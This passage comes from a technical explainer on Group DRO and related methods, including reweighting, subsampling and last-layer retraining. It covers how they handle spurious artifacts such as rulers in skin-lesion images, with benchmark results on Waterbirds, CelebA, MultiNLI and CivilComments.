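Some recent methods address groups whose loss stays high whatever the model does, perhaps because many of their images are ambiguous or have the wrong diagnosis. Bartelds and colleagues show that such a group can eventually receive all the weight. In their experiments, Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its long recordings raised the loss, even though Spanish was among the languages that the model recognised best. They divide the loss in the exponent by q_g + α, so that a group's weight grows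 more slowly the larger it already is. Together with batches of matched audio length, this change reduced the error rate of the worst language by up to 47.1%. If the losses in the ruler example never changed, standard Group DRO would move all the weight to melanomas without a ruler. With the modified update and α = 0.1, the weights would settle at about 0.67 for that group and 0.33 for benign lesions with a ruler.

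Other methods also limit the influence of one group. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested minimizing the average loss of the k worst groups. With k = 2, this caps each group's weight at one half. *STaR-DRO* (2026) smooths the group losses over time and gives a group extra emphasis only for the part of its weight above an equal share, up to a fixed maximum. Groups that are not unusually hard keep their normal influence, but the method adds several settings to tune.

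Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, try to reduce the tuning. Their objective subtracts a penalty, (τ/2) Σ_g (q_g − 1/m)², which keeps the group weights close to equal. With τ = 0 this is ordinary Group DRO, and with a very large τ the weights stay fixed at 1/m. For the losses in the ruler example, τ = 4 gives weights of 0.125, 0.475, 0.30 and 0.10, in the order of the tables. They learn τ by bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another, instead of training one model for each candidate τ. The inner problem fits the last layer to the training images, and the outer problem adjusts τ and the rest of the network to lower the worst-group loss on the validation images. They prove that this generalizes about as well as an exhaustive search over τ, and they extend it to images without artifact labels. However, the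 validation images become training data for most of the network, and in the ruler example only 20 of them are melanomas without a ruler.

Other methods allow new images within a group to differ from the training images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let each image's internal features, the inputs to the network's last layer, shift by up to ε/√n_g in the direction that raises the loss. Small groups get a wider margin because a few images are less likely to represent the whole group. In tests where the minority group's images differed between training and testing, this method remained accurate where existing ones failed. It could help with a new camera or ruler design if the change resembles a small shift in those features. Jo and colleagues search for the worst shift with a single gradient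 step. Shen and colleagues criticise this as a poor approximation and derive an exact formula for two-class problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also aims for robustness to changes within groups.

Two recent optimizers handle data that arrive in pieces or stay in different places. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues accepts any number of samples from 1 to m at each step, and developers can stop it at any time without fixing the number of steps in advance. It needs on the order of m log m/ε² samples, which is close to the theoretical minimum. This flexibility is useful when experts label new images at an uneven pace, but much less so when a labelled dataset already exists. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (2026) proves a comparable rate for training spread over a network of computers.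 Neither proof establishes much about how fast the loss falls in deep networks, for which theory has advanced more slowly.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove a guarantee for one non-convex model, a single artificial neuron. Under conditions on the input distribution, their algorithm finds parameters whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-group error, even if some labels are wrong. Its rule for updating the group weights also gave promising results in language-model training. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) covers a broader class of non-convex problems and uses Group DRO as an example, but it too depends on a condition on the shape of the objective.

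Statistical theory has so far dealt with simpler models. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant for linear classifiers that combines labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, with unlabelled data from the place of use. Guo and colleagues show that when the sources are very similar, or when one source takes nearly all the weight, the estimated parameters may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so standard confidence intervals can be wrong. They construct intervals that remain valid in both cases. Their method does not apply directly to groups defined by class and artifact, because it compares how the diagnosis depends on the image in each source, and every image in such a group has the same diagnosis.

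## Why Group DRO needs strong regularization or early stopping

Group DRO acts only on training losses, so it has little loss left to reduce once a network fits all its training images. The average loss is the sum of the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the images. No loss is negative, so a group's loss cannot exceed the average loss divided by that group's share. In the ruler example, melanomas without a ruler make up 2% of the images. If ordinary training brings the average loss down to 0.0001, their loss is at most 0.005. If the average loss is zero, every group's loss is also zero, so the same parameters minimize both the average and the worst-group loss.

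A network can reach this point by using the ruler to classify most images and memorizing the exceptions from details unique to each photograph, such as a particular hair. New melanomas without a ruler lack those details, so the network classifies them as benign.

Regularization makes it harder for the network to memorize training examples. Weight decay, also called an ℓ2 penalty, adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Early stopping ends training before the network can memorize much.

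### The experiment by Sagawa and colleagues

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary training with Group DRO under three levels of regularization. They started from a pretrained ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from the pretrained language model BERT for MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The artifact is the presence of words such as "never", which are much more common in contradictions.

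With standard settings, the researchers trained the image networks with a weight decay (λ) of 0.0001 for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. For strong weight decay, they raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they kept λ at 0.0001 but trained for only one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and regularization | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
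|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
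| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

The zero-loss problem is clearest on CelebA. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted nearly every training image and scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. With strong weight decay, neither could fit every image, so the choice of objective began to matter. Ordinary training fitted the other groups at the expense of the worst one, whose training accuracy fell to 40.4%. Group DRO kept that group's training accuracy at 93.4%, and most of this accuracy carried over to the test set.

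Regularization alone did not fix the poor worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, strong weight decay lowered its worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. With strong weight decay, it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA and 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds. With early stopping, it was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower on the three datasets.

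Two results do not fit this simple explanation. On Waterbirds with standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher than ERM's, although both methhad perfect training accuracy. A network can have perfect accuracy while its loss is still above zero, and the group weights may have affected what the network learned early in training. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay left worst-group accuracy the same or made it worse, and only early stopping helped.

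Strong weight decay also left some groups with a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than others. In the Waterbirds network trained with Group DRO, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The group adjustment described in the previous section is meant for such uneven gaps. With C = 2, the value that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

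On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) also saw an improvement on Waterbirds but none on CelebA or MultiNLI, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

### Why group weights lose their effect

Weighting the loss has a strong effect early in training, but the effect then fades. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. At first the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classed as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from training without weights.

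The shape of the loss explains why. Let the margin m measure how far an image's output score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Multiplying this by a weight w gives

w e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w),

which is the loss of an image whose margin is smaller by ln w. A weight of 43, for example, has the same effect as reducing the margin by 3.8. This is a large change when margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing. Compared with a margin of several hundred, 3.8 is negligible.

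Weight decay limits this growth by penalizing large parameters, so the weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. The weights' influence then depends partly on the developer's choice of λ, which Byrd and Lipton considered an odd way to control it.

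According to theory, training moves the parameters of a linear classifier toward the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is the largest possible for parameters of a given length. This classifier depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect that also covers weights learned during training.

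Group DRO updates its weights during training, but *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this does not avoid the problem in linear models and very wide networks. The paper's simplest proof is for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training images. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the images, so the parameters can move only within the space that the images span. Exactly one point in that space fits all the images. The weights therefore affect the path of training, but every method that reaches zero loss ends at that point.

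Zhai and colleagues compared ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO on six images of handwritten digits. All three methods ended with the same parameters, even with a regularization penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods produced different models.

They also proved that, for very wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss of the regularized network falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularized ordinary training by at most an amount on the order of √ε. Group DRO is therefore useful only if the penalty is strong enough to reduce training performance. The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely and that the networks are so wide they behave almost like linear models. They do not cover early stopping, and a ResNet50 may behave differently.

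### Why large networks may prefer the artifact

If the weights do not determine which zero-loss solution a network finds, the deciding factor may be how many examples each solution requires it to memorize. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed that large models tend towards the solution that requires memorizing the fewest.

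In the ruler example, the rule "ruler means melanoma" misclassifies 650 of the 10,000 images, which the network would then have to memorize. A lesion-based classifier that is right 88% of the time in every group leaves 1,200 to memorize, so a large network would tend to use the ruler unless the lesion-based classifier were right more than 93.5% of the time. A small network cannot memorize that many images and has to accept some errors. If all four groups count equally, the ruler rule has an error rate of 50% and the lesion-based classifier 12%, so the small network does better by using the lesion.

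The researchers tested the idea by varying model size. They trained with fixed weights inversely proportional to group frequency instead of Group DRO. On CelebA they used a ResNet10, a small image network, and increased its width by a factor of up to 96. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide versions that made no training errors had a worst-group test error above 60%. On Waterbirds they trained classifiers of different sizes on features from a fixed pretrained network. The best had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for those that fitted every training image. Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the larger ones.

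Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples helped isolate the cause. Larger models did worse on the minority groups only if the majority groups were much bigger and the artifact was a clearer signal than the true features. Larger models did better when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the artifact's signal with noise.

A theorem makes the memorization argument precise for a linear classifier with one feature for the class, one for the artifact and N noise features. The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest parameter vector w that satisfies

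yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where xᵢ is the example and yᵢ is its class, coded as +1 or −1. To memorize an example, the classifier needs a component of w along that example's noise features. With many noise features, these directions are almost perpendicular, so each memorized example adds a similar amount to the squared length of w. There is a solution based on the artifact whose squared length is at most a + b·n_min, where n_min is the number of minority examples. Any solution that ignores the artifact has a squared length of at least c·n, where n is the number of all examples and a, b and c are positive constants. If the minority is small enough, the artifact gives the shorter vector.

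Under these conditions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds when N is large enough. Without noise features, it can be below one quarter on the same kind of data. But the theorem requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to be in the majority groups, compared with about 95% in Waterbirds and 93.5% in the ruler example. The simulations mostly used 90%, which is closer to real data.

### Evidence that strong weight decay is not always necessary

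Later experiments with pretrained models are more favourable to large networks. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the width and depth of several image and language models under ordinary training. Larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. These findings do not directly contradict the 2020 results, because those came from training with group weights.

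LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, came closer to the conditions of Group DRO by balancing the classes, though not the groups. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters without early stopping. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving with size even among models that fitted every training image.

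In the same study, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA by sampling the smaller class more often or raising its weight. Worst-group accuracy first rose, then collapsed as training continued. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on blond men, the minority group within the smaller class, and say well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent it. Group DRO emphasizes these images much more than class balancing does. Balancing the classes makes each image of a blond man appear about 3.4 times as often as in ordinary training, while sampling all four groups equally makes it appear about 29 times as often.

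Careful tuning can also replace strong weight decay on some datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The best Group DRO model on CelebA used the standard weight decay of 0.0001 and a low learning rate of 0.00001, and it performed best at about epoch 15 of 60. Its worst-group accuracy of 86.9% matched the 86.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had achieved with a weight decay of 0.1. On Waterbirds, the best model still used a weight decay of 1.0 and came from about the sixth of 360 epochs. Without early stopping or a weight decay above 0.0001, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell by an average of 10.3 points over four datasets.

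Their tuning also helped ordinary training, which reached worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 60.0% and 41.1% in the 2019 experiment. Some of Group DRO's apparent advantage in that experiment therefore came from the baseline's settings. Such results are not easy to reproduce, however. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), ordinary training with weight decay reached a similar 78.9% on Waterbirds but only 44.8% on CelebA.

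Recent work still treats regularization as part of the method. In 2026, Delzer and Bender used an unusually large weight decay to keep Group DRO from overfitting minority images. For language models, *STaR-DRO* recommends a weight decay of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, often higher when there are many groups or very small ones. It also advises waiting until at least the second epoch to start group weighting, since early losses can be high simply because the model has not yet learned useful features. Applying Group DRO only to the last layer also limits memorization, because that layer has far fewer parameters than the full model. Nguyen and colleagues found that this made the results much less sensitive to the strength of the regularization penalty.

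These results suggest that a developer who trains a whole network with Group DRO needs to limit how closely the network fits the minority groups. Strong weight decay is one way to do this, and on CelebA a low learning rate with early stopping worked just as well.

### Signs of too little or too much regularization

Developers can usually see which way to adjust the settings by plotting training and validation accuracy for each group after every epoch.

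| Pattern in the curves | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy near 100% in every group, validation accuracy much lower in a minority group | Regularization too weak | CelebA with standard settings |
| Validation accuracy in the worst group peaks early, then falls or swings widely | Training too long | Waterbirds after about 100 epochs, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues |
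| Training and validation accuracy both low or erratic in several groups | Regularization too strong | CelebA with a weight decay of 1.0, where Nguyen and colleagues found that Group DRO failed |
| High training accuracy in the large groups, low in a minority group | Training is sacrificing that group | CelebA under ordinary training with strong weight decay |
| Small gaps in the large groups, a large gap in the smallest | Adjustment C too small | Waterbirds with C = 0 |
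| Small groups more accurate than large ones | Adjustment C too large | Waterbirds with C = 4 |

If the fourth pattern appears under Group DRO, the group weights may be changing too slowly, or the group may contain many wrong labels. More regularization would not solve either problem.

The right penalty for one dataset can be useless or harmful on another. For example, a weight decay of 1.0 worked on Waterbirds but failed on CelebA. The learning rate also has to change with the weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues lowered it from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds when they raised the weight decay to 1.0.

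Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing how strongly to regularize and when to stop training. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and more epochs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving that, in a regression model, relying on a spurious feature can reduce the loss on test data with the same correlation.

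Validation curves are hard to interpret for small groups. The ruler example has only 20 validation images of melanomas without a ruler, so a drop from 80% to 70% between two epochs could easily be chance. The training curve for the same group is steadier because it covers 160 images. If training accuracy reaches 100% and the group's loss keeps falling towards zero, the network is probably memorizing those images, and a stronger penalty or an earlier stop is worth trying even before the validation curve clearly declines.

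## Reweighting, subsampling and retraining the last layer

Group DRO changes its group weights throughout training. Simpler methods use the same groups but fix the balance between them in advance. Reweighting gives images from small groups more weight, and subsampling discards images from large groups. Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained in the usual way and balances the groups only while refitting the final layer.

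### Fixed weights and discarded images

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its group's frequency. With N images in m groups and n_g images in group g, the weight is

w_g = N / (m n_g).

The factor m makes the average weight 1. Subsampling instead keeps a random selection from each group, equal in size to the smallest group. For the ruler example, the two methods give these values:

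| Group | Images | Weight | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 800 | 3.13 | 200 (25%) |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 200 | 12.5 | 200 (100%) |
| Benign, ruler | 450 | 5.56 | 200 (44%) |
| Benign, no ruler | 8,550 | 0.29 | 200 (2.3%) |

With these weights, every group has the same total weight of 2,500. Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and sample each group with equal probability, which has the same effect on average. Subsampling keeps only 800 of the 10,000 images. Reweighting and subsampling both remove the link between ruler and class, because half of the melanomas and half of the benign lesions then have a ruler, measured by weight for reweighting and by number of images for subsampling.

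### Why the two methods give different models

With unlimited data, reweighting and subsampling have the same solution, as Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) show in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. Each group's share of the data cancels against its weight, so the weighted average loss is

Σ_g (n_g/N) w_g L_g = (1/m) Σ_g L_g.

Reweighting and subsampling both minimize the plain mean of the group losses. With limited data, however, reweighting estimates the loss on benign lesions without a ruler from 8,550 images, while subsampling estimates it from 200.

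Subsampling and reweighting also differ in large networks. As the previous section explained, weights lose their effect once a network fits every training image. Subsampling changes which images the network has to fit, so it can change the result even without regularization. Idrissi and colleagues showed this in a simulation with an easily learned artifact, a true feature and 1,200 noise features that a model could use to memorize examples. Subsampling produced a model that relied on the true feature, while reweighting did so only with careful early stopping.

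They found the same pattern on real benchmarks. When they considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling.

Early stopping makes reweighting behave more like subsampling. If training on the ruler data draws 10,000 images, with equal probability for each group, it will use each melanoma without a ruler about 12 times but only about 2,170 of the 8,550 benign lesions without one. Idrissi and colleagues calculate that their best reweighted model on CelebA had been trained on only 44% of the majority images when training stopped.

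The disadvantage of subsampling is its higher variance. In experiments on the last layer, Stromberg and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy varied more between runs with subsampling than with reweighting on almost all datasets. They suggest that this is because the training set is smaller and the result depends on which images remain. In the ruler example, two random selections of 200 benign lesions without a ruler would share only about five images. Averaging models trained on several selections reduces this variation but requires more training runs.

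### What fixed weights cannot do

Training with inverse-frequency weights minimizes the mean of the group losses, which can be low even when one group's loss is high. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 in three groups and 0.9 in the fourth, and another has a loss of 0.4 in every group. The first model has the lower mean, 0.3 against 0.4, so reweighting would select it. Group DRO would select the second, whose worst-group loss is 0.4 instead of 0.9.

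Other weights might fix this case, but Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which no fixed weights work. It has two data points and one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The Group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0. The following losses have this property:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Weighted loss |
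|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | w |
| Group DRO solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Here w is the weight of point 1 and 1 − w is the weight of point 2. At least one of these weights is 0.5 or less, so θ₁ or θ₂ always has a lower weighted loss than the Group DRO solution.

This cannot happen if the losses are convex. Halfway between θ₁ and θ₂, a convex loss would be at most 0.5 on both points, which is better than 0.6. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, suitable weights exist in the convex case. Finding these weights still requires solving the Group DRO problem, because they depend on its solution.

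### Experiments with simple balancing

Two studies compared the methods directly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the CivilComments dataset, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the artifact.

| Dataset | Reweighting (Sagawa) | Group DRO (Sagawa) | Reweighting (Idrissi) | Subsampling (Idrissi) | Group DRO (Idrissi) |
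|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 83.3 | 88.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | – | – | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group DRO was better on all three of their datasets, but only its 12.9-point advantage on MultiNLI is clearly more than chance. The worst groups in the image test sets are small, and the standard errors were between 1.1 and 2.8 points. The 3.4-point advantage on Waterbirds is about twice its standard error, and the 5.6-point advantage on CelebA is about one and a half times its standard error.

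Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same tuning budget for every method and five runs per setting. They found no significant difference between the three methods except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO was again far ahead. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for Group DRO and 33 for reweighting. They therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

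They suggest that MultiNLI is different because its artifact is less dominant. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features. Subsampling to equal groups would discard 96% of the data to remove a fairly mild correlation. Skin images may be similar, since Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between artifacts and malignancy. If so, Group DRO could have a larger advantage there than on Waterbirds.

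Balancing only the classes requires no artifact labels for the training images. Reweighting the classes raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%, while subsampling them lowered it to 69.6%, perhaps because subsampling can discard most of a rare group. In the ruler example, reducing the 9,000 benign lesions to 1,000 would leave only about 50 of the 450 with a ruler. The ruler would also still predict the class, since 80% of melanomas but only 5% of benign lesions would have one.

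### When discarding images makes sense in theory

Theory suggests why discarding images from larger groups can lower worst-group error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studies the max-margin classifier, whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. A large group is more likely to contain extreme examples, especially if its distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. These examples can push the boundary towards the smaller groups. Making the groups equal in size removes this asymmetry, and the paper proves that doing so lowers worst-group error under heavy tails.

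*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) asks how well any method could do. For changes in how common each class is, it proves that the excess error in the hardest case is at least

1 / (600 n_min^(1/3)),

where n_min is the number of images in the smaller class and excess error is the error above the best achievable level. The size of the larger class does not appear in the bound, so adding more of its images cannot remove this limit. Halving the bound requires eight times as many minority images. The bound itself is tiny, about 0.0003 for 200 images, so it describes how slowly the error must fall and does not predict its size.

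The result applies to nonparametric classification, which assumes very little about how the classes differ. In practice, thousands of benign lesions may still help a network learn what borders and pigment look like. This is a reason to learn the features from all the images and use balanced data only to decide how much weight each feature gets.

### Retraining the last layer, step by step

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and called it deep feature reweighting (DFR). They argue that a network that relies on an artifact has often also learned the right features, but its last layer gives the artifact too much weight.

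To test this, they trained networks on Waterbirds and replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without minority images improved from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could therefore recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

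DFR has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the training images by ordinary training. This step needs no artifact labels.
2. Take a set of held-out images with artifact labels and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
3. Run these images through the network and store the inputs to its last layer. For a ResNet50, these are 2,048 numbers per image, called features.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the stored features by logistic regression.
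5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

With two classes, step 4 minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ holds the features of image i, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and w and b are the new weights and offset. The last term is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so removes features that do not help. Its strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the held-out images and testing on the other half, then refitted on all of them.

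The next table gives their results in percent, with the Group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues for the first three datasets.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
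| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR used no artifact labels for the training data, yet it roughly matched Group DRO on three datasets and was 3 points behind on MultiNLI. The comparison is not entirely even, because DFR fitted its last layer to validation examples that Group DRO used only for tuning. On Waterbirds, the validation set contains more waterbirds on land than the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that developers with such labelled data should use it to improve the model as well as to choose settings.

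### Why the images must be new and balanced

The last layer should be retrained on images that were not used to train the rest of the network. Nguyen and colleagues, who independently developed a similar method, trained the network on 70% of the training images and used Group DRO to refit the last layer on the other 30%. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA, compared with 75.2% and 69.2% when they refitted the last layer on images already used to train the network. A network has often memorized its minority training images, so their features may not resemble those of new images from the same group.

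The group balance of the held-out set matters just as much. Earlier work had found that retraining could help even when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, and their experiments pointed to group balance. Retraining helped greatly when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but did not improve on ordinary training when the two sets had the same group proportions. They had first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, but this did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs.

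The main constraint is therefore the number of minority images. The validation set in the ruler example has 20 melanomas without a ruler, so a balanced set would have only 80 images for fitting 2,048 weights. Holding out 30% of the training images would provide another 48 melanomas without a ruler, but the network would have fewer images for learning its features.

Group DRO can make better use of the held-out images than reweighting or subsampling. On the same features, Nguyen and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 90.2% with Group DRO, 87.1% with reweighting and 81.1% with subsampling. On MultiNLI the figures were 78.0%, 67.0% and 64.0%. Their subsampling result does not directly test DFR, which also averages ten fits. When they used Group DRO to retrain the whole network on the same 30% of images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 79.8%.

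### Tests of whether the last layer is enough

Retraining the last layer cannot help if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, they could not recover the vehicle from the features with high accuracy. They succeeded when the correlation was 99%, or when the bottom half showed simpler objects such as clothes.

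Their ImageNet experiments show a less extreme limit. Standard networks tend to recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on skin images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* In their training set, only benign lesions had coloured patches, as in the ISIC data that Rieger and colleagues described. Le and colleagues created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

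| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |

DFR found many more of the cancers, but the false alarm rate among benign lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. Le and colleagues report the gain for malignant lesions without a patch, which were the worst group before retraining. The lowest accuracy in any group improved less, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

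Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the layer that supplies the features. DFR had removed some that responded only to patches, but it kept others that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Reweighting whole features cannot separate two signals within one neuron. This evidence comes from activation maps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate.

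After DFR, both classes were easier to classify with a patch than without one. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would reveal the class. Developers who create a missing group artificially should paste artifacts onto images of both classes to prevent this.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Artifact labels for fitting | Computation | Tuning | Known weaknesses |
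|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | All training images | Similar to ordinary training | Sensitive to weight decay and stopping time | Weights lose their effect when the network fits every image |
| Subsampling | All training images | About an eighth of Group DRO's time per epoch | Works with weak regularization | Discards most data, varies between runs |
| Group DRO, whole network | All training images | Similar to ordinary training, often with many tuning runs | Regularization, group step size and adjustment C | Overfits small groups |
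| DFR | A balanced held-out set | Minutes after ordinary training | One penalty | Depends on the features already learned |

All four methods also need artifact labels on validation images to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for Group DRO and 17.2 for reweighting.

In 2025, Hill and colleagues still described DFR as the best last-layer method, ahead of versions that need fewer artifact labels. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than both DFR and Group DRO. The most consistent of these was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds generated images that break the link between artifact and class. However, their minority groups were extremely small, and they applied Group DRO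 to an already biased network instead of using it from the start. The ranking may be different with hundreds of minority images.

Researchers now also use last-layer methods on large models pretrained on images and text. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), Zhu, Cui and colleagues keep such a model fixed and train a linear classifier to predict the group instead of the class. During training they add a multiple of ln(n_g/N), the log of the group's share of the training data, to each group's score. For the ruler data, the added term could be −3.9 for melanomas without a ruler and −0.16 for benign lesions without one. The classifier has to learn higher scores for rare groups to offset this term, which is removed after training. They then sum the weights of the groups in each class to get a classifier that predicts the class.

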